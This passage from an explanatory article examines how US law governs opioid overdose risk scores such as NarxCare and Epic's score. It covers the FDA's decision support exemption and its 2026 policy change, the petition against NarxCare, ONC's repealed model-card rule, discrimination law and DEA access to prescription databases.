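| Chance to respond first | Usually at least 30 days | If the doctor offers one |
| Independent review | Automatic if the plan rejects an appeal | None, though the patient can complain |

Bamboo Health suggests that patients contact the state database's administrator or the medical board if they think a doctor has wrongly denied them a controlled drug. Neither is much of a substitute for an appeal. The administrator can help with a wrong entry but doesn't decide who gets a prescription, and a medical board deals with doctors' conduct, usually long after the patient needed the medicine.

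Medicare's rules don't require a plan to tell members about every screening result, and an appeal against a plan's restriction doesn't oblige any doctor to prescribe. A plan has to notify members only when it proposes to limit their access, which is the decision that could hurt them. This also answers much of the worry about frightening people, because a plan that screens thousands of members doesn't have to write to all of them.

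A clinic could do something similar before tapering or stopping long-term opioid therapy because of a flag. It could show the patient the entries behind the score, ask for an explanation, and have a second clinician review the decision. The patient should keep receiving the current dose in the meantime unless it poses an immediate danger. An emergency department can't give 30 days' notice to someone with kidney stones, but the doctor can still show the patient the listed prescriptions and ask whether they are right.

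## Which laws and regulators govern opioid risk scores?

No US regulator has to approve an opioid risk score before clinicians see it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, has some power over prediction software, but in January 2026 it announced that it would not regulate many risk scores. A federal rule requires health record software companies to explain their predictive tools to users until around the end of December 2026, when its repeal takes effect. Discrimination law covers the clinics and pharmacies that use the scores, but it usually helps patients only after they have been refused treatment.

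States adopted NarxCare as part of their prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs), and Epic supplied its score with record software that hospitals already used. Neither route to clinicians includes a federal check on whether the score is accurate or helps patients. In an article excerpted in Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management*, clinicians complain that such tools entered care "without rigorous external validation, public data sharing, or regulatory approval".

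### When is decision support software a medical device?

Software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA can demand evidence before a company sells it. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

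1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

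The verdicts in this table are inferences from the guidance, not FDA decisions.

| Criterion | NarxCare Overdose Risk Score | Epic Opioid Risk Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met | Probably met |
| 2. Medical information | Probably met, but open to challenge | Probably met |
| 3. Supports recommendations | Not met, because it gives a single score | Not met, for the same reason |
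| 4. Basis open to review | Doubtful | Depends on what clinicians can see |

The first criterion also excludes software that analyses a "pattern", but the FDA uses that word for repeated measurements of a signal, such as readings from a continuous glucose monitor, and not for a series of prescriptions.

Under the second criterion, well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance to the patient's care. Opioid dose and overlapping sedatives should easily meet this criterion. The number of pharmacies a patient has used is more debatable, and drugs a vet prescribed for the patient's dogs are not information about the patient's health.

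Both scores fail the FDA's third criterion because they give a clinician a specific output rather than options. A list of possible treatments for arthritis would meet the criterion. The agency is concerned about automation bias, since a clinician who sees one answer may be less likely to look for others.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for NarxCare to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the method, the data behind the model and the results of validation, even if the algorithm is proprietary. In one of its examples, the FDA treats software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device. The developer says it trained the software on 100,000 cases, but doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables led to a recommendation.

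Bamboo Health discloses more than this imaginary developer. It publishes validation figures, and the newer version of its Overdose Risk Score displays the main factors behind each result. But the FDA asks for validation results partly so that clinicians can judge how a score would perform on their own patients, and they can't judge that from the published positive predictive value of 75%. The Overdose Risk Score may therefore fail the fourth criterion. NarxCare's opioid score has a stronger claim to meeting it, because anyone can check its arithmetic.

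None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy. A score that missed nine in ten patients who came to harm could still qualify for the exemption if its documentation included this miss rate. However, the statute allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to remove a product's exemption, after notice and a period for comment, if the Secretary finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

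### The FDA's change of policy on risk scores

Until this year, FDA policy was less favourable to the companies. Under its 2022 guidance, the exemption did not cover software that produces a risk score or probability, and software that looks for possible opioid addiction was listed as an example of a regulated device. The FDA issued new guidance without the opioid example on 6 January 2026, and a corrected version, which it lists as final, on 29 January. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the agency also deleted the statement about risk scores and gave an example of a score that it would not regulate.

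Such a score still fails the third criterion, so it is legally a device. But if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria, the FDA intends to use "enforcement discretion", which means it won't enforce the device requirements. At an online meeting in March 2026, an FDA official confirmed that this policy covers a single risk score where providing one is clinically appropriate.

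*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of FDA slides for the same meeting, gives examples of when the agency would enforce the requirements. It would not enforce them for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the software also used genetic data with no established relevance, or if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, which would leave the clinician too little time to review the basis for the prediction.

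Epic's score looks like the first of these cases. It predicts an event within a year from ordinary health records, and nobody has to act on it within minutes. If clinicians can see what it is based on, the FDA probably won't regulate it. NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score gets the same treatment only if it meets the fourth criterion. Its use in emergency departments adds doubt, since a doctor treating someone with kidney stones has little time to examine a formula, but the FDA says an acute setting doesn't decide the question by itself.

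The guidance is not binding, and the FDA could change it again without a new law. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency issued it without seeking public comment, and calls this unusual for changes of this size. For now, a company that properly documents a new opioid score can reasonably expect no review. Even without proper documentation, it has little reason to expect a quick challenge.

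### The petition against NarxCare

In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit that works on preventing substance use disorder, asked the FDA to act against NarxCare, Bamboo Health's risk-scoring software. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the center wanted the agency to declare the software a misbranded medical device, send the company a warning letter, order a recall and tell clinicians not to use the scores.

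Lynn Webster, who helped create the Opioid Risk Tool and is a senior fellow at the center, was among the petition's supporters. He said he made up his mind after reviewing the records of a doctor accused of improper prescribing "totally based on a risk score". In his view, the records did not justify an investigation. He argued that doctors need enough information about how a score works to override it, but he did not object to scoring patients as such.

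Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) reports Bamboo Health's reply that NarxCare was "expressly exempt from FDA regulation" because it only helps clinicians decide and makes no clinical recommendations. Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina who has evaluated prescription databases, called this "splitting hairs". The reply is also incomplete, because software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt only if it meets all four criteria, including the one about independent review. Software that only displays records has a separate exemption, but NarxCare calculates a score from them.

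The FDA never ruled on that argument. On 21 July it rejected the petition as "not within the scope" of its petition process. This fits the agency's general position, described in HBW Insight's *Citizen Petitions Are No Place To Request Enforcement Action*, that such petitions are the wrong way to ask it to act against a company. The rejection therefore doesn't show that the FDA considers NarxCare exempt or found its scores safe.

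Others were petitioning the FDA to regulate less. A lawyer writing in JD Supra's *Unpacking Averages* had asked it in February 2023 to rescind the 2022 guidance. After six months without a decision, he looked up how long the agency usually takes to decide petitions and concluded that he might not live to get an answer. BioWorld reported a second petition, from law professor Barbara Evans, who argued that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The 2026 revision gave critics of the old guidance much of what they wanted, whether or not the petitions influenced it.

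### The rule on explaining predictive tools

The other federal rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, so software companies have a strong reason to meet ONC's conditions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that since January 2025, companies have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These cover who built and paid for the tool, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, the data used to train it, how well it performs, and how it will be maintained and monitored. Companies also have to manage the tool's risks.

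The rule applies to tools supplied as part of certified record software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. It therefore covers the Epic score but probably not NarxCare, which Bamboo Health supplies through state databases, even when the NarxCare report opens inside a patient's record. The rule entitles the software's users, but not patients, to the information.

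ONC proposed abolishing these "model cards" in December 2025. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency's reasons were that nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful and that abolishing them suited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason has some merit, since a busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 facts about an alert. But a hospital committee deciding whether to switch the alert on might well read them, and the rule had been in force for less than a year.

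The final rule, announced on 26 October 2026, is milder than the proposal in most respects. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria. The proposal would have removed 34. The final rule still removes the model card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, so that figure doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

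Most of the changes in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) take effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027. As of early December, the disclosure duty is therefore still law, but only for a few more weeks. After that, a hospital that wants to know how Epic validated its score will have to rely on published studies, its contract or Epic's goodwill.

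The repeal is also at odds with the FDA's new policy, which leaves a risk score unregulated on the assumption that clinicians can review its basis. The ONC rule had required record companies to supply much of the information needed for that review.

### Discrimination through a decision tool

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include both software and paper forms. As issued, the rule required hospitals, clinics and other covered organisations, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those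 tools.

The Opioid Risk Tool would clearly need a check because its points differ by sex, and so would models that use age or psychiatric diagnoses. NarxCare is a harder case because Bamboo Health says the tool doesn't use race or ethnicity, and a count of prescribers isn't a measure of disability, even though sick people tend to have more prescribers. A hospital that looks only for the listed inputs could overlook NarxCare, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to tools that use none of them.

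The rule puts the duty on the organisation that uses a tool, not the company that sells it. It doesn't prohibit using these characteristics or require equal error rates, which a single threshold often can't provide. A hospital also needs to know a tool's inputs before it can check them, and learning them will be harder without the model cards.

Disability law gives some patients a more direct claim. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) generally protects people with opioid use disorder (OUD), including those who take prescribed buprenorphine or methadone. It mostly excludes people currently using drugs illegally, but a clinic can't deny them health services because of that drug use if they are otherwise entitled to the services. The Justice Department said in 2022 guidance that turning patients away because they take medication for OUD can violate the ADA. In 2019, it settled with a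 Virginia medical practice that had refused a new patient an appointment because he took buprenorphine.

Ryan Ward, the Florida man whom six pharmacies turned away, would struggle to prove a similar case of discrimination because he never learned why they refused him. A risk score can make discrimination harder to prove, because a pharmacist can cite a high score without mentioning buprenorphine. If the score is high partly because it counts buprenorphine doses, as the original Overdose Risk Score may have done, then refusing someone because of the score comes close to refusing them because of their treatment, though the patient would still have to persuade a court of that.

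Patients in chronic pain can also qualify as disabled, but many of their complaints will fail because courts are reluctant to treat a disagreement about medical treatment as discrimination. A doctor who examines a patient, considers the score and decides on a lower dose has a good defence, even if the decision is bad. A clinic that refuses to see anyone above a certain score faces much greater legal risk, because it has not assessed the individual patient.

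### Police access to prescription databases

State laws require pharmacies to report the controlled drugs they dispense, and most states also require prescribers to check the resulting record. Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) investigators can see it too. Jennifer Oliva notes in *Dosing Discrimination* that doctors and pharmacists whom the agency considers too free with controlled drugs can face anything from a criminal investigation or a suspended licence to prison.

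States have tried to limit this access, with little success. Oregon required a court order based on probable cause, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that the DEA's power to issue its own subpoenas overrode the state law. Another appeals court enforced a DEA subpoena for New Hampshire's records in 2022. Oliva argued in an earlier article that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, may require the DEA to get a warrant.

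*Ruan v. United States* (2022) gives doctors some protection. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorised, so an honest mistake about a high-scoring patient is not a crime. But the clinicians' article in Drug Policy Facts reports that many doctors have abruptly cut or stopped opioids despite the ruling. Doctors can also lose their practices before they are acquitted, as Lesly Pompy did in Michigan.

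### Oliva's case for FDA regulation, and the objections

Oliva argues that the FDA already has the authority to regulate the scores and should use it. Clinicians use them to diagnose and treat patients, which is what medical devices are for. Yet nobody had to show that the scores improved patients' health. She argues that market pressure won't correct this because clinicians don't freely choose the product. The law requires them to open the database, and they take the score seriously because they fear the DEA. She wants the FDA to test whether the software is safe and effective, as it does for other devices.

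Her best argument is about choice. A hospital can stop using a bad sepsis alert, but a doctor in a state that displays Narx Scores can't easily avoid them. Her legal argument was stronger in 2022, when new FDA guidance excluded risk scores from the exemption. The statute hasn't changed since, so the FDA still has the authority she describes, but it has announced that it often won't use that authority.

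She illustrates the problem with an invented patient, a 30-year-old Black veteran who takes a sedative for post-traumatic stress disorder and hydrocodone for a bowel disease. Her doctor, who is under DEA investigation, learns that the database has flagged her and stops the hydrocodone. FDA review might have removed or improved the flag, but it would not have ended the investigation, and a frightened doctor could have stopped the hydrocodone because of her prescription list alone.

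Opponents of FDA regulation object to its cost. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute and held back useful software. A company with customers in more than 20 states can presumably afford a review, but a university hospital that builds its own screener may not be able to. Strict rules could therefore leave the market to the companies that Oliva distrusts most.

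Delays from regulatory review matter more for opioid scores than for many devices, because the drug supply changes quickly. A model trained before illegal fentanyl became widespread needs new weights, and reviewing each version would keep the old one in use for longer. The FDA can reduce this problem by approving planned updates in advance, a power that Congress confirmed in 2022. Companies don't always update quickly without regulation either.

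One objection to FDA regulation is that doctors should be free to consult whatever information they find useful, and that the FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine. This is persuasive for a calculator that a doctor chooses to open, but much less so for a score that appears because state law requires the doctor to check a database. However, Ben Zegarelli, a lawyer who specialises in medical devices, told Axios that treating NarxCare as a device could put the FDA in conflict with some state laws.

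FDA review also wouldn't guarantee a good test. In 2023 the agency approved AvertD, the genetic test for OUD risk, although its outside advisers had voted 11 to 2 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. But the review required the company to submit a study, and it let independent experts criticise the evidence in public before doctors could use the test. NarxCare's scores reached clinicians without a required study or a public review by independent experts.
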